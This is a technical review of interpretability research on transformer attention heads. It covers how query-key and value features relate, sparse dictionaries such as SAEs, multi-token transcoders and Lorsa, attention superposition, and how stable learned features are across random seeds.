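$$s_{qk} \approx \gamma\,(u_q\cdot x_q)(u_k\cdot x_k)$$

$u_q$ and $u_k$ are the two directions in the residual stream, and γ is a constant. The fitted version keeps the rotary embeddings, so its γ varies with position. On new factual questions, the three tokens with the highest approximate scores overlapped with the real top three by 75% to 80% on average. In a second task, choosing between web documents, the overlap for one Qwen head was only 64%.

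To test the key direction, Sun and colleagues removed its contribution from all the keys, then added it at eight standard deviations to the key at the end of one option. They targeted each option in turn, so the model would choose the target 25% of the time if the change had no effect. As a control, they steered the values at the same token and kept the attention pattern fixed.

| Model | Gain from restoring the pattern | Gain from restoring the whole output | Target chosen after steering keys | Target chosen after steering values |
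|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 42 points | 47 points | 56% | 25% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 57 points | 66 points | 76% | 25% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 27 points | 36 points | 88% | 25% |
| Qwen3 4B | 20 and 28 points | 28 and 36 points | 90% | 25% |

(The two gains for Qwen are for its two heads separately. The steering results are for both together.)

The control is weaker than it looks because editing a value does little unless the head attends to that token, and for most targets the head was probably attending elsewhere. The experiment that restored only the attention pattern doesn't have this problem, so it is better evidence that the argument mainly changes features that direct attention rather than the letter the head copies.

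The task may also partly explain the single dimension, as it may for the rank of 1 that Lee and colleagues found for categories. Every prompt here ends with the same request for a letter, so the queries probably differ little in the ways that matter. The result shows that one key direction works across many different questions, but in ordinary text these heads' attention may also depend on other features. The answer-selection head in Haiku, for instance, responds to many different markers of relevant content.

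Sun and colleagues put the answers in random order, so the correct answer can have any letter. Like the lookback stories, their prompts make routing and content nearly independent by design. This helps tell the two apart, but it removes whatever coupling exists in natural text.

### How strongly are routing and content coupled?

Jermyn and colleagues tested whether the information that attention moves depends on where it moves, using an 18-layer language model. If it does, they reasoned, features learned from both should describe an attention layer better than features learned without information about movement. For the joint features, they used multi-token transcoders, which learn what to detect at the attended position, which mix of the layer's attention patterns to use, and what to write at the destination.

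Jermyn and colleagues' first baseline used features from an ordinary SAE. For each feature in each text, they took the one head that moved it most and compared the results by eye with transcoder features on the same texts. They thought the transcoder features looked slightly cleaner and easier to interpret. They call this a "weak update" towards coupling, partly because they weren't sure the comparison was fair. Limiting each SAE feature to one head favours the transcoder, which can combine several, but choosing that head anew for each text favours the SAE, because a transcoder feature's mix of heads is fixed. They had not yet tried moving the SAE features through all the heads at once.

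For the second baseline, which gave quantitative results, they trained an encoder and decoder as an SAE and trained another decoder to predict the attention layer's effect from the same feature activations, using one head per feature. The second decoder could not influence the encoder, so only the SAE's objective determined when features were active. They compared this with a transcoder that also had one head per feature but whose encoder could adapt to the attention task.

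The baseline did somewhat better when very few features were active and the error was large. Otherwise it was comparable or substantially worse. Its features were also much harder to interpret, since many attended broadly or combined unrelated behaviours. Jermyn and colleagues conclude that routing and content are probably coupled and that it's best to study them together.

The second result has another possible explanation. An SAE has to reconstruct everything in the residual vector, including information that no head in the layer moves. The transcoder's encoder can ignore that information, so the transcoder could do better even if routing and content were independent. A better baseline would have an encoder trained to reconstruct only what the layer's OV maps can move, without access to the attention patterns. If the transcoder still did better, coupling would be a more convincing explanation.

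The transcoders also use the model's attention patterns without explaining how they arise, so the experiment tests whether content goes with particular patterns, not whether it goes with particular query and key features.

Other results suggest that any link between the features that direct attention and the features that are moved is loose. Jermyn and colleagues grouped transcoder features that use nearly the same mix of heads, and so share an attention pattern. Some groups had a common theme, such as predicting delimiters or continuing repeated code. But the features within a group move different things, so one pattern can carry many kinds of content. Group sizes followed a smooth power law, with no clear split between patterns that carry one kind of content and those that carry many.

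Coupling is easier to see in an early-layer head that Luger and colleagues examined. The head has three apparently unrelated behaviours: it attends from "776" to "1" in "1776", from one part of a long word to an earlier part, and from one line break to the previous one. They plotted the main directions of variation in the head's queries, keys and outputs, and each plot showed a separate cluster for each behaviour. Knowing why this head attends is therefore enough to predict roughly what it moves. That isn't surprising, since the first part of a year from 1000 to 1999, for example, is always "1". The clusters don't show whether content varies freely within each behaviour.

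In a standard transformer, each attention head pairs one search with one fixed way of retrieving content. *Compositional Attention* (2021) separates the two and chooses a retrieval for each search according to the context, so eight searches and eight retrievals allow 64 combinations instead of eight. This design outperformed standard attention on several kinds of task, including some with data unlike the training data. The extra combinations would help only if it were sometimes useful to retrieve different kinds of content with the same search. However, choosing between retrievals also adds computation, which might explain some of the gain.

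### Separate inputs for matching and content

Some newer architectures go further and give queries, keys and values different inputs. Wang (2026), in *Role-Decoupled Attention Residuals*, starts from a design that replaces the residual stream's running sum with a weighted average of earlier states $s_i$:

$$h = \sum_i \alpha_i\, s_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{\,w\cdot \text{norm}(s_i)}}{\sum_j e^{\,w\cdot \text{norm}(s_j)}}$$

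Each layer has its own learned vector w. In the original design, queries, keys and values all come from the same average h. Wang's version learns a second vector w for the values, so they come from a different average than the queries and keys. This increases the number of parameters by less than 0.01%.

Wang trained models with 120 million and 343 million parameters on 2 billion tokens, using five random seeds for each size. The version with separate averages had a lower loss in all ten comparisons. The mean reductions were 0.030 and 0.025, which correspond to perplexities 3.0% and 2.4% lower. (Perplexity is the exponential of the loss.)

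Control runs with one seed, stopped after 0.5 billion tokens, suggest that the extra parameters and computation don't explain the lower loss. In the smaller model, separate averages lowered the loss from 3.542 to 3.499. Computing two averages and then merging them gave 3.541. Fixing the values' input to a nearly equal mix of earlier states gave 3.539, so giving the values a different input wasn't enough unless the model learned which input to use.

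The advantage shrank during training. For the larger model, it fell from 0.066 after 0.25 billion tokens to 0.025 after 2 billion, and it's unclear how much would remain after a full-length training run. Even if the advantage lasts, it is evidence that matching and content benefit from different weightings of the earlier layers, not that they need different dictionaries. Both averages combine the same earlier states, so one dictionary trained on those states could describe both, with only the strengths of the features differing.

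The earlier *MUDDFormer* (Xiao, Meng and colleagues, 2025) gave queries, keys, values and the residual path their own mixtures of earlier layers, with weights that depend on the token. In a model with 405 million parameters, one shared mixture gave a perplexity of 11.09 and four separate mixtures gave 10.83. The final version, which also moved some MLP capacity to later layers, reached 10.77. Replacing the mixture for queries or keys with the ordinary residual stream raised perplexity to about 10.9, while doing the same for values raised it to 11.05. Direct access to earlier layers therefore seems to help values more than queries or keys.

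He, Liu and colleagues (2026) suggest a reason in *Do Value Vectors in Deep Layers Need Context from the Residual Stream?* In the last third of a model's layers, they replaced the usual values with vectors that each layer looks up in a table with one entry per vocabulary item. These values depend only on the token's identity, while queries and keys still come from the residual stream and can use context.

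Restricting the values this way improved the models. In models with 780 million parameters and the same training compute, the loss fell from 0.722 to 0.714 bits per byte, and the average score on 21 benchmarks rose from 0.260 to 0.272. In a smaller test, computing the values from the token's embedding alone gave a loss of 0.845, and adding back the usual contextual value gave the same loss. Several layers had learned to give the contextual part a weight near zero.

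In these layers, the features that direct attention differ from the features that are moved about as much as they can. A list of the vocabulary would be a complete value dictionary, while the key dictionary would still need features for context. This applies only to late layers, and giving every layer context-free values made the models worse. That makes sense given the lookback results, because a drink's place in the story depends on context, so a table of tokens couldn't supply it as a payload.

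These models could also adapt to their restriction. Their earlier layers may have moved the contextual information that late layers would move in an ordinary model. The experiments show that a model can work well with very different key and value features, but not that existing models have them.

### Matching on the values themselves

The opposite experiment is to make a head match on the same vectors it moves. Gao and Xu (2026), in *Keyless Attention*, remove the keys and compare queries directly with values:

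$$s_{qk} = \frac{(W_R W_Q x_q)\cdot(W_V x_k)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

The extra matrix $W_R$ converts a query into the coordinates of the values. This design is meant to save memory, since the model no longer has to store keys. But it also forces a head of size 64 to use the same 64 dimensions of the residual stream for matching and for content.

Gao and Xu prove that attention scores computed from values instead of separate keys can reproduce any standard QK form exactly if the head is as wide as the residual stream and $W_V$ is invertible. The product $W_R W_Q$ is then set to $W_V^{-\top}W_K^\top W_Q$. With smaller heads, an exact match is possible only if every direction that affects the score on the key side lies in the space that $W_V$ reads, and ordinary models are not guaranteed to meet this condition.

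They first trained five models with 280 million to 1.5 billion parameters on only 30 million tokens, repeated several times. Keyless attention had a slightly higher perplexity in the smallest model, 33.84 against 33.71, and a lower one in the other four. These runs are weak evidence about whether keys are useful, because the models soon began to overfit. A restriction can help an overfitting model by making the training text harder to memorise.

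A more realistic run trained a model with 3 billion parameters for one pass over about a billion tokens. Keyless attention had worse perplexity (25.80 against 24.83) but about the same average accuracy on six tasks (35.9% against 35.5%). Gao and Xu attribute the higher perplexity to slower training, because each update to $W_V$ now changes both where the head attends and what it moves. Checking this would require a longer run.

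*Do Transformers Need Three Projections?* (2026) reports a similar cost for using one matrix for both keys and values. The table puts it beside the designs that separate the inputs:

| Design | Change | Parameters | Training tokens | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang | Values get their own mixture of earlier layers | 120M and 343M | 2B | 3.0% and 2.4% lower |
| Xiao and colleagues | Four separate mixtures replace one | 405M | 7B | 2.3% lower |
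| *Do Transformers Need Three Projections?* | Keys and values are the same | 300M and 1.2B | 10B | 3.1% higher |
| Gao and Xu | Queries are compared with values | 3B | 1B | 3.9% higher |

The last two designs are more similar than they seem, because the product $W_R W_Q$ has the same shape as $W_Q$, so a single query matrix could learn exactly the same function. Gao and Xu found that leaving out $W_R$ made a small model worse, and they conclude that matching needs a separate matrix. But any benefit of $W_R$ must come from how the model trains, since $W_R$ adds no new ability to match.

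A head without separate keys can still match on different features from the ones it moves, because a value vector has room for both. The modest harm from sharing therefore doesn't show that the features are the same. The heads that Sun and colleagues studied need roughly one dimension to choose an option and three to represent its letter. A keyless head could store all four in its values, with its queries reading only the first dimension and $W_O$ passing on only the other three. A simple way to check this in a trained keyless model would be to compare the directions in value space that the queries read with the directions that $W_O$ passes on.

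## Should each head have its own dictionary?

Comparing the keys and values of one head makes sense only if the head is a sensible unit to study. But a head can do several unrelated jobs or share a job with other heads. A sparse dictionary works well for a head that does several jobs, because each job can have its own features. Shared jobs are harder to handle, because the training data for one head's dictionary includes only that head's part of the job.

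### When several heads share one behaviour

Attention superposition is the hypothesis that one behaviour is spread over several heads, each of which also takes part in other behaviours. In 2024, Anthropic researchers built a small artificial example in which two heads carry out five behaviours.

Suppose four heads together move the information that a text is in French, and each contributes a quarter of the squared length of the combined value vector. A dictionary trained on all four heads' values can represent this with one feature whose activation is 1. Four separate dictionaries each need their own feature, with activation 0.5, and a reader has to notice that the four features belong together.

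Separate dictionaries may also miss the behaviour. If we ignore all other features, the joint dictionary minimises $(1-f)^2 + \lambda f$, which gives $f = 1 - \lambda/2$. Each separate dictionary minimises $(0.5-f)^2 + \lambda f$, which gives $f = 0.5 - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 1.2, the joint dictionary keeps the feature at 0.4, while all four separate dictionaries set it to zero.

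In theory, a model might divide its work like this because splitting relational information across many small heads limits interference when the model has too few dimensions to keep everything apart (*A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, 2025).

In many newer models, "one head" is ambiguous because several query heads share one key vector and one value vector per token. This is called grouped-query attention, and *Focusing on Language* (2025) notes that Llama 3 uses it. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 query heads per layer but only eight sets of keys and values, so a layer would need 48 dictionaries instead of 96. Each key dictionary then describes what four heads can match on. If one of the four responds to two features in the same way and another responds to them differently, the shared key has to keep the features distinct. The key features can therefore be finer than some of the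 heads need.

### One dictionary for a whole layer's output

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one SAE per layer on the outputs of all heads together. They took each head's attention-weighted sum of values, before the output matrix, and joined the 12 resulting vectors in a GPT-2 Small layer into one vector of 768 numbers. They joined the vectors so that a single feature could draw on several heads.

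The dictionaries had an L0 of 3 to 21, depending on the layer, and recovered 76% to 99% of the loss relative to replacing the output with zero. Kissane and colleagues judged about 80% of the sampled features interpretable.

Each dictionary direction $d_i$ consists of 12 slices, one per head, so its weights show which heads write it. The share of head k is

$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k}\rVert}{\sum_j \lVert d_{i,j}\rVert}$$

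(This share depends on the coordinates of the values, unless one first multiplies each slice by its head's output matrix.)

Kissane and colleagues surveyed all 144 heads by reading the ten features with the largest share for each head. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads, so the researchers estimate that at least 90% of the heads are polysemantic, meaning they have several unrelated roles.

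Head 10.2 seemed both to copy digits and to complete web addresses. In a check that didn't use the SAEs, ablating this head raised the loss on artificial texts for each task more than ablating any other head in its layer.

The 90% figure is less certain than this one case. Deciding whether ten features are "related" takes judgement, and a head with one abstract role can look like a head with many concrete ones. For example, the many uses of the answer-selection head in Claude 3.5 Haiku may be a single behaviour.

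*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026), a larger survey, supports the same conclusion. It sorts the attention of all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B into types of operation, leaving out attention sinks, and finds that almost every head mixes several. The median head's most common operation accounts for less than a quarter of its non-sink attention. This result also depends on the categories, which seem to separate nearby from distant tokens. A head that copies relevant names from anywhere in the text would then count as mixed.

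Heads that look redundant can also differ. GPT-2 Small has two induction heads in layer 5, and Kissane and colleagues suspected from their top features that head 5.1 needs a longer match than head 5.5. They confirmed this in tests with repeated random tokens. Head 5.1 gave the expected token less than 0.3 of its attention when only one token matched, but over 0.7 when two or more did. Head 5.5 gave it about 0.7 with only one matching token.

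They then took longer matches from ordinary text and replaced a token so that only one token still matched. Head 5.1's attention fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43. The two heads differ in their queries and keys, but both copy the token they attend to, so a dictionary of what they move could easily fail to distinguish them.

The layer-wide dictionaries also helped identify the position signal in the indirect object task. Three features in layer 5 suggested that the signal records whether the repeated name came before or after "and". To test this, Kissane and colleagues ran prompts that had other names and extra text but kept this relation to "and". They then used the outputs of layers 5 and 6 from these prompts to replace the original outputs at the second mention of the repeated name. The model retained 93% of its preference for the correct name, relative to replacing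 the outputs with zero. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", it retained 43%. The "order" that Makelov and colleagues labelled in the queries of the name movers may therefore partly be the name's position relative to the word "and".

### Several jobs in one head

The clearest example of a head with unrelated jobs is one in Claude 3.5 Haiku that links the parts of years, the parts of long words, and successive line breaks. Researchers first knew it as a line-width head because it helps work out the current line's length. Luger and colleagues found the other two behaviours by looking at ordinary text, and the three cover most of what they saw the head do.

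Even here, labels did not fully describe the behaviour. Judging by the features involved, the year behaviour applied to every year from 1000 to 1999, but when Luger and colleagues tried each year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

They also point out that a head can do several jobs without superposition, which a neuron in an MLP layer can't. A neuron writes along a single direction, so if it responds to two unrelated things, later layers need the outputs of other neurons to tell which occurred. A head can write each behaviour along a different direction, so later layers can distinguish them from that head's output alone. They haven't determined whether the line-width head works this way.

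If a head has three behaviours that form separate clusters, its own query, key and value dictionaries should describe it well. So if a large share of heads are polysemantic, that is a reason to use dictionaries, but it doesn't show that each dictionary should cover more than one head.

That requires evidence that heads share behaviours, and this evidence is more disputed. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists several signs of superposition, including polysemantic heads and output features that draw on more than one head. It also cites an earlier write-up of the GPT-2 survey as showing that attempts to interpret over 90% of heads failed. Kissane and colleagues instead describe the result as heads having more than one role.

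Luger and colleagues suspect that superposition occurs but wrote in May 2026 that they had no confirmed example in a real language model. Their higher standard requires behaviour that is hard to understand from any one head and becomes clear only when several are viewed together. This excludes cases where each head does something intelligible and the heads jointly produce a complex result.

### Multi-token transcoders

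Jermyn and colleagues tested sharing by training a model in which each feature could use several heads, then restricting each feature to one. Their multi-token transcoder takes the residual stream of a whole text and predicts an attention layer's output in three steps:

1. An encoder reads the residual vector at every position k and computes sparse feature activations $f_i(x_k)$, as in an SAE.
2. Each feature moves between positions according to its own attention pattern, a learned mixture of the patterns of the layer's heads.
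3. A decoder writes each feature's direction $d_i$ at the destination, scaled by the activation that arrived there.

With $a_{ih}$ for the weight of head h in feature i's mixture, the prediction at position q is

$$\hat y_q = b + \sum_i d_i \sum_{k \le q} P^{(i)}_{qk}\, f_i(x_k), \qquad P^{(i)} = a_{i0}I + \sum_h a_{ih}A^h$$

The identity matrix I lets a feature stay where it is. This matters when the transcoder predicts the residual stream after the whole layer, because it can then imitate the MLP too.

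Jermyn and colleagues trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. Many features had clear attention patterns. One attends to whatever breaks a regularity, such as the occasional 2 in a list of 1s. Others attend positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one. Jermyn and colleagues don't know what this pattern is for, but no single head could produce it, since attention weights are never negative.

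In the restricted version, each feature keeps only one head from its mixture. At equal error, this version usually had two to four times the L0 of the unrestricted one. Its features also looked worse, and more often attended between tokens that seemed unrelated. Jermyn and colleagues say these results moderately raised their confidence in attention superposition.

An increase in L0 of this size is roughly what one would expect if a typical feature needs two to four different attention patterns. To imitate an equal mixture of two heads, the restricted transcoder can use two copies of the feature, one for each head. But L0 would rise by the same amount if several heads moved the same content for different, intelligible reasons, which could happen if one head moved it because it is recent and another because it is relevant. This explanation fits the L0 figures, though it doesn't easily account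 for the less intelligible features.

In either case, a dictionary of moved content becomes much more economical when its features can use more than one head.

### Values from two layers at once

Sharing may also extend across layers. Jermyn and colleagues trained three SAEs on values from the 18-layer model: one on all the heads in layer 4, one on all those in layer 10, and one on both sets together. They chose layers 4 and 10 because those had the clearest induction heads. At the same combined error, the joint dictionary needed about half as many active features as the two separate dictionaries together. At the same L0, its normalised error was about 0.3 lower. They take this as significant evidence that attention representations extend across layers.

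The saving would be half if every active feature in one layer had a partner in the other, but this could happen without the heads jointly computing anything. The residual stream carries information forward, so a feature present at a token in layer 4 will often still be there in layer 10. If heads in both layers read it, their values have a common cause, and one feature can describe both even if the heads attend to different tokens for different reasons. A residual-stream dictionary that covers several layers could explain the saving equally well.

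Jermyn and colleagues may also have exaggerated the advantage when they added the normalised errors of the separate SAEs and divided by √2. If normalised error has its usual meaning, the share of variance that a dictionary misses, they should have divided by 2 to get the average for two layers of equal variance. Dividing by √2 would then count two dictionaries that each miss 40% of the variance as missing 57%. Comparing the squared errors directly would settle this.

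### Replacing a layer with many simpler heads

Another way to give up the original heads is to learn new ones. Anthropic first tried an attention replacement layer, which has many more heads than the original and learns to imitate its output. Each new head should carry out one behaviour, so training penalises complicated heads by

$$\big(\lVert W_{QK}\rVert_*\,\lVert W_{OV}\rVert_*\big)^\beta, \qquad \tfrac12 < \beta < 1$$

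where $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ are the matrices of the QK form and the OV map, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values.

β has to lie in this range for the penalty to separate unrelated rules. Suppose two independent rules have the form "if A came earlier and the current token is B, predict C", each with rank-1 matrices of nuclear norm 1. If each rule has its own head, the total penalty is 2. If one head holds both rules, its nuclear norms are 2 and 2, so the penalty is $4^\beta$, which exceeds 2 when β is above one half.

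However, an induction head should not be split. If it matches in $N$ dimensions and copies in $M$, with all singular values equal to 1, its penalty is $(NM)^\beta$. Splitting it into $M$ heads that each copy one dimension gives a total penalty of $M N^\beta$, which is larger when $\beta < 1$.

This definition of a unit is appealing because it makes no assumption about how many dimensions a behaviour has. Jermyn and colleagues found some replacement heads that followed single rules and others that performed induction, but the results were messy. They had trouble scaling the method and had no clear measure for choosing between versions, so they turned to simpler experiments.

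Low-Rank Sparse Attention, or Lorsa, by He and colleagues, makes the same idea trainable by fixing how much each head can move. Every Lorsa head reads one number from each position and writes along one direction:

$$z^h_q = \sum_{k\le q} A^h_{qk}\,(w_v^h\cdot x_k), \qquad \hat y_q = \sum_{h\,\in\,\text{top }K} z^h_q\, w_o^h$$

Here h indexes the Lorsa heads, and $A^h$ is a newly learned attention pattern. At each position, only the K heads with the largest $z^h_q$ contribute. Training minimises the error in the layer's output.

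| Model | Original heads per layer | Lorsa heads per layer | Separate QK forms | Active Lorsa heads per token | Parameters, original layer and Lorsa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | about 6,000 | 96 | 64 | 2.25M and 18M |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | about 32,000 | 256 | 128 | 64M and 512M |

Lorsa heads share query and key matrices, with 64 heads sharing each pair in Pythia and 128 in Llama. The shared matrices have as many dimensions as those of an original head. He and colleagues would have preferred one-dimensional matching too, but performance dropped significantly when they reduced the dimension, especially below that of the original heads. Jermyn and colleagues also had trouble with rank-1 QK features.

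Lorsa has a sparse dictionary for content but none for queries or keys. A Lorsa head's $w_v^h$ is close to a value feature, but its QK form is as dense as an ordinary head's. To find out what a Lorsa head matches on, He and colleagues look up which existing SAE features contribute to its attention.

One Lorsa head in Pythia predicts "you" by induction. The main query-side features identify the current token, such as "thank" or "with". On the key side, some features identify the previous token and others identify the current token as "you". The word the head moves therefore also helps determine where the head attends.

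Lorsa heads seem about as interpretable as SAE features. In 24 comparisons across the layers of Pythia, automated scores were significantly higher for Lorsa in six and for SAEs in three, with no significant difference in the other 15. Among the Lorsa heads, He and colleagues also found familiar types, including induction heads, name movers and heads that attend to a sink.

Llama has attention heads for arithmetic. At the end of "36+62=", three of them carry information about the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to a last digit of 4, 5 or 6, and another to a last digit of 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three. This dictionary therefore needs three units to move what a person would consider a single piece of content.

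About 25% of Lorsa heads correspond to several original heads, which He and colleagues count as evidence of superposition. Their "you" head divides almost equally between heads 5.0 and 5.7 of Pythia. But each of those heads performs induction on its own, so this example wouldn't meet Luger and colleagues' standard. They could simply be two similar heads doing the same work.

Like dictionaries for single heads, Lorsa can fragment a behaviour, though by content rather than by head. Each unit writes along one direction, so an induction head that copies any word has to become many units, such as one for "you", one for "ve" and one for surnames. Kissane and colleagues likewise found hundreds of features that each predict one token by induction. Luger and colleagues make this objection to multi-token transcoders as well.

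Most Lorsa heads are inactive, a problem Lorsa shares with SAEs trained on attention outputs. The two methods also make errors of similar size and direction, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be. The ICLR version of the paper (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds induction heads that work on characters within tokens. It also adds an early experiment that replaced every part of a toy transformer with sparse units and found clean circuits.

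The same group, OpenMOSS at Fudan University, extended this to real models in February 2026. The resulting complete replacement models combine transcoders for MLP layers with Lorsa for attention layers, according to *Llamascopium*, OpenMOSS's software library for training sparse dictionaries. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced a tool that graphs how these units influence each other in Qwen3-1.7B in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*.

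Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lists the pairs of query and key features that contribute most to each Lorsa unit's attention. These pairs explain why queries and keys match, which Lorsa alone does not. They come from QK attribution, the method already used with residual-stream dictionaries, rather than from separately trained query and key dictionaries.

### Sharing features without merging heads

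The comparisons so far mostly concern values and outputs. Queries and keys are different because each head applies its own softmax to its query-key scores. These scores are never added across heads, as outputs are in the residual stream. An explanation of why head 5.1 attends to a token must therefore use that head's scores, even if another head helps to move the same information.

The heads could still read the same features. Bushnaq and colleagues decompose each layer's query matrix for all heads together, and find that the components typically span several heads. Their method does not penalise this, since a component that spans six heads counts the same as one that serves a single head. This finding is therefore better evidence that heads read common directions than that they carry out a common behaviour.

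The dictionaries that Wynroe and Sharkey trained on attention patterns also suggest that heads share features. In layer 2 of GPT-2 Small, 144 live query features were enough for 12 heads. If the heads shared none of them, each head would have only 12 features on average.

Their design shares query and key features across heads but gives each head its own table of interactions, which suits both facts. Heads 5.1 and 5.5 could use the same features for earlier tokens, and their tables could weight the longer match differently. To test whether this design is better than a separate dictionary for each head, one could train both kinds to reproduce the same attention patterns and compare how many active features each needs at equal error, much as Jermyn and colleagues did for values. None of these studies has made that comparison for queries and keys.

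## How can a real difference between dictionaries be told from a training artefact?

A head's key dictionary may differ from a residual-stream dictionary because the head uses different features. But two dictionaries trained on the same activations also differ if they start from different random weights. Before interpreting a mismatch between keys and the residual stream, we need to know how well two residual-stream dictionaries match when only their starting weights differ.

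### How much changes with the random seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 features each on an MLP layer of Pythia 160M. The SAEs were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in the random seed for their initial weights. Paulo and Belrose then used the Hungarian algorithm to pair each feature in one SAE with exactly one in the other, making the average cosine similarity as high as possible. They did this once for encoder directions and once for decoder directions, and counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

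Only 42% of the features were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 features on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. The share of unmatched features fell slowly as more runs were added. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched features were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations.

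Other work gives much higher figures. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) found that 94% of features matched between GPT-2 Small SAEs of the same size. Those SAEs were mostly smaller and used an $L_1$ penalty instead of TopK, and a match required only a decoder cosine above 0.7. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) reports a consistency score of 0.80 for TopK SAEs with well-chosen designs, but this is an average correlation, not a share of matching features.

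The largest study is Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2's residual stream and estimated each feature's chance of reappearing in another run:

$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{r=1}^{95} \mathbf 1\Big[\max_j \cos\big(d_i^{(0)}, d_j^{(r)}\big) \ge 0.7\Big]$$

Here $d_i^{(0)}$ is a decoder direction in the reference run and $d_j^{(r)}$ is one in run r. The average was about 75%. The table compares several kinds of SAE, all with 16,384 features. Stable features reappear in at least 95% of runs and unstable ones in at most 5%. (JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate activation threshold for each feature.)

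| SAE type | L0 | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with $L_1$ penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |

Longer training reduced the unstable share for TopK, but it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

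Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable features span similar subspaces in every run, even though the individual directions change. They reproduced this with 32-dimensional synthetic data in which 80 true features pointed in generic directions and 20 shared a single plane. SAEs found the 80 generic features in nearly every run, but the features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, because many sets of directions describe a plane almost equally well.

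This could be especially a problem for keys, since a head projects everything it reads into 64 dimensions. I expect key dictionaries to be less reproducible than residual-stream ones, but nobody seems to have published a match rate between seeds for keys or queries.

### Dictionary size changes the features too

Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs, with 768 to 98,304 features each, on one layer of GPT-2 Small. In the second-smallest SAE, 657 of the 1,536 features had no match in the smallest. The match rate was 57%, compared with 94% for SAEs of equal size.

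Some unmatched features in the larger SAE carry information that the smaller one misses. One is active on "make sure", and the smaller SAE's reconstructions are noticeably worse where this feature is active. But a larger dictionary can also contain different features without capturing anything new. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can use six features, two of them active for any coloured shape. A dictionary with nine features can have one for each combination, such as "blue square", with only one active at a time. The second dictionary has a lower sparsity penalty, although both represent the same model activations.

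Leask and colleagues tested whether real features combine in this way by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 features. The second SAE split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts, including ones for scientists, famous people and Germany. The parts resembled the features of smaller SAEs trained directly on the model.

A key dictionary with a few hundred live features will therefore look different from a residual-stream dictionary with tens of thousands, regardless of what the head reads. This also limits what we can conclude from Wynroe and Sharkey's comparison of 2,400 entries with 16,000.

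### Random transformers also give interpretable features

Clear labels don't show that a dictionary has found something the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. In most copies, the random weights had the same mean and variance as the trained ones. A language model described 100 features from each SAE, and the researchers tested whether these descriptions could identify the tokens that activate each feature.

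The scores were often similar for trained and random models, especially at larger sizes. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random embedding every time it occurred, and the scores fell to near chance. So much of the structure that makes features interpretable probably comes from the text itself. Unlike features from trained models, those from random models tended to activate on only one or a few distinct tokens and didn't become more abstract in later layers.

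Seed stability is a better way to tell a real difference from a training artefact. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of features that were stable across seeds fell sharply, though many features still had good descriptions.

Good reconstruction doesn't show that a dictionary has found the real features either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four types of SAE on synthetic activations built from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three types explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

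A useful control for attention heads would keep the trained residual stream, replace $W_K$ with a random matrix that has the same singular values, and train an SAE on the resulting fake keys. If this SAE's features differ from the residual stream's as much as the real key features do, the difference comes from compression to 64 dimensions, not from anything the head learned to match.

### Matching features from different spaces

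Residual-stream features have 768 coordinates and key features have 64, so their directions can't be compared as they stand. Let residual feature i have activation $f_i$, decoder direction $d_i$ and encoder direction $w_i$. Let key feature j have activation $g_j$, decoder direction $u_j$ and encoder direction $e_j$. There are four ways to compare the dictionaries (for queries or values, $W_Q$ or $W_V$ replaces $W_K$):

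| Method | Formula | Does a change of basis distort it? |
|---|---|---|
| Push residual features forward | $\cos(W_K d_i,\; u_j)$ | Yes |
| Pull key features back | $\cos(w_i,\; W_K^\top e_j)$ | No |
| Correlate activations over tokens t | $\text{corr}_t\big(f_i(x_t),\; g_j(k_t)\big)$ | No |
| Swap dictionaries | $\text{KL}(A \,\Vert\, \hat A^{\text{res}}) - \text{KL}(A \,\Vert\, \hat A^{\text{key}})$ | No |

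The last column assumes that the trained key dictionary changes basis along with the keys. But the basis affects which features an SAE learns, and no matching method can correct for that.

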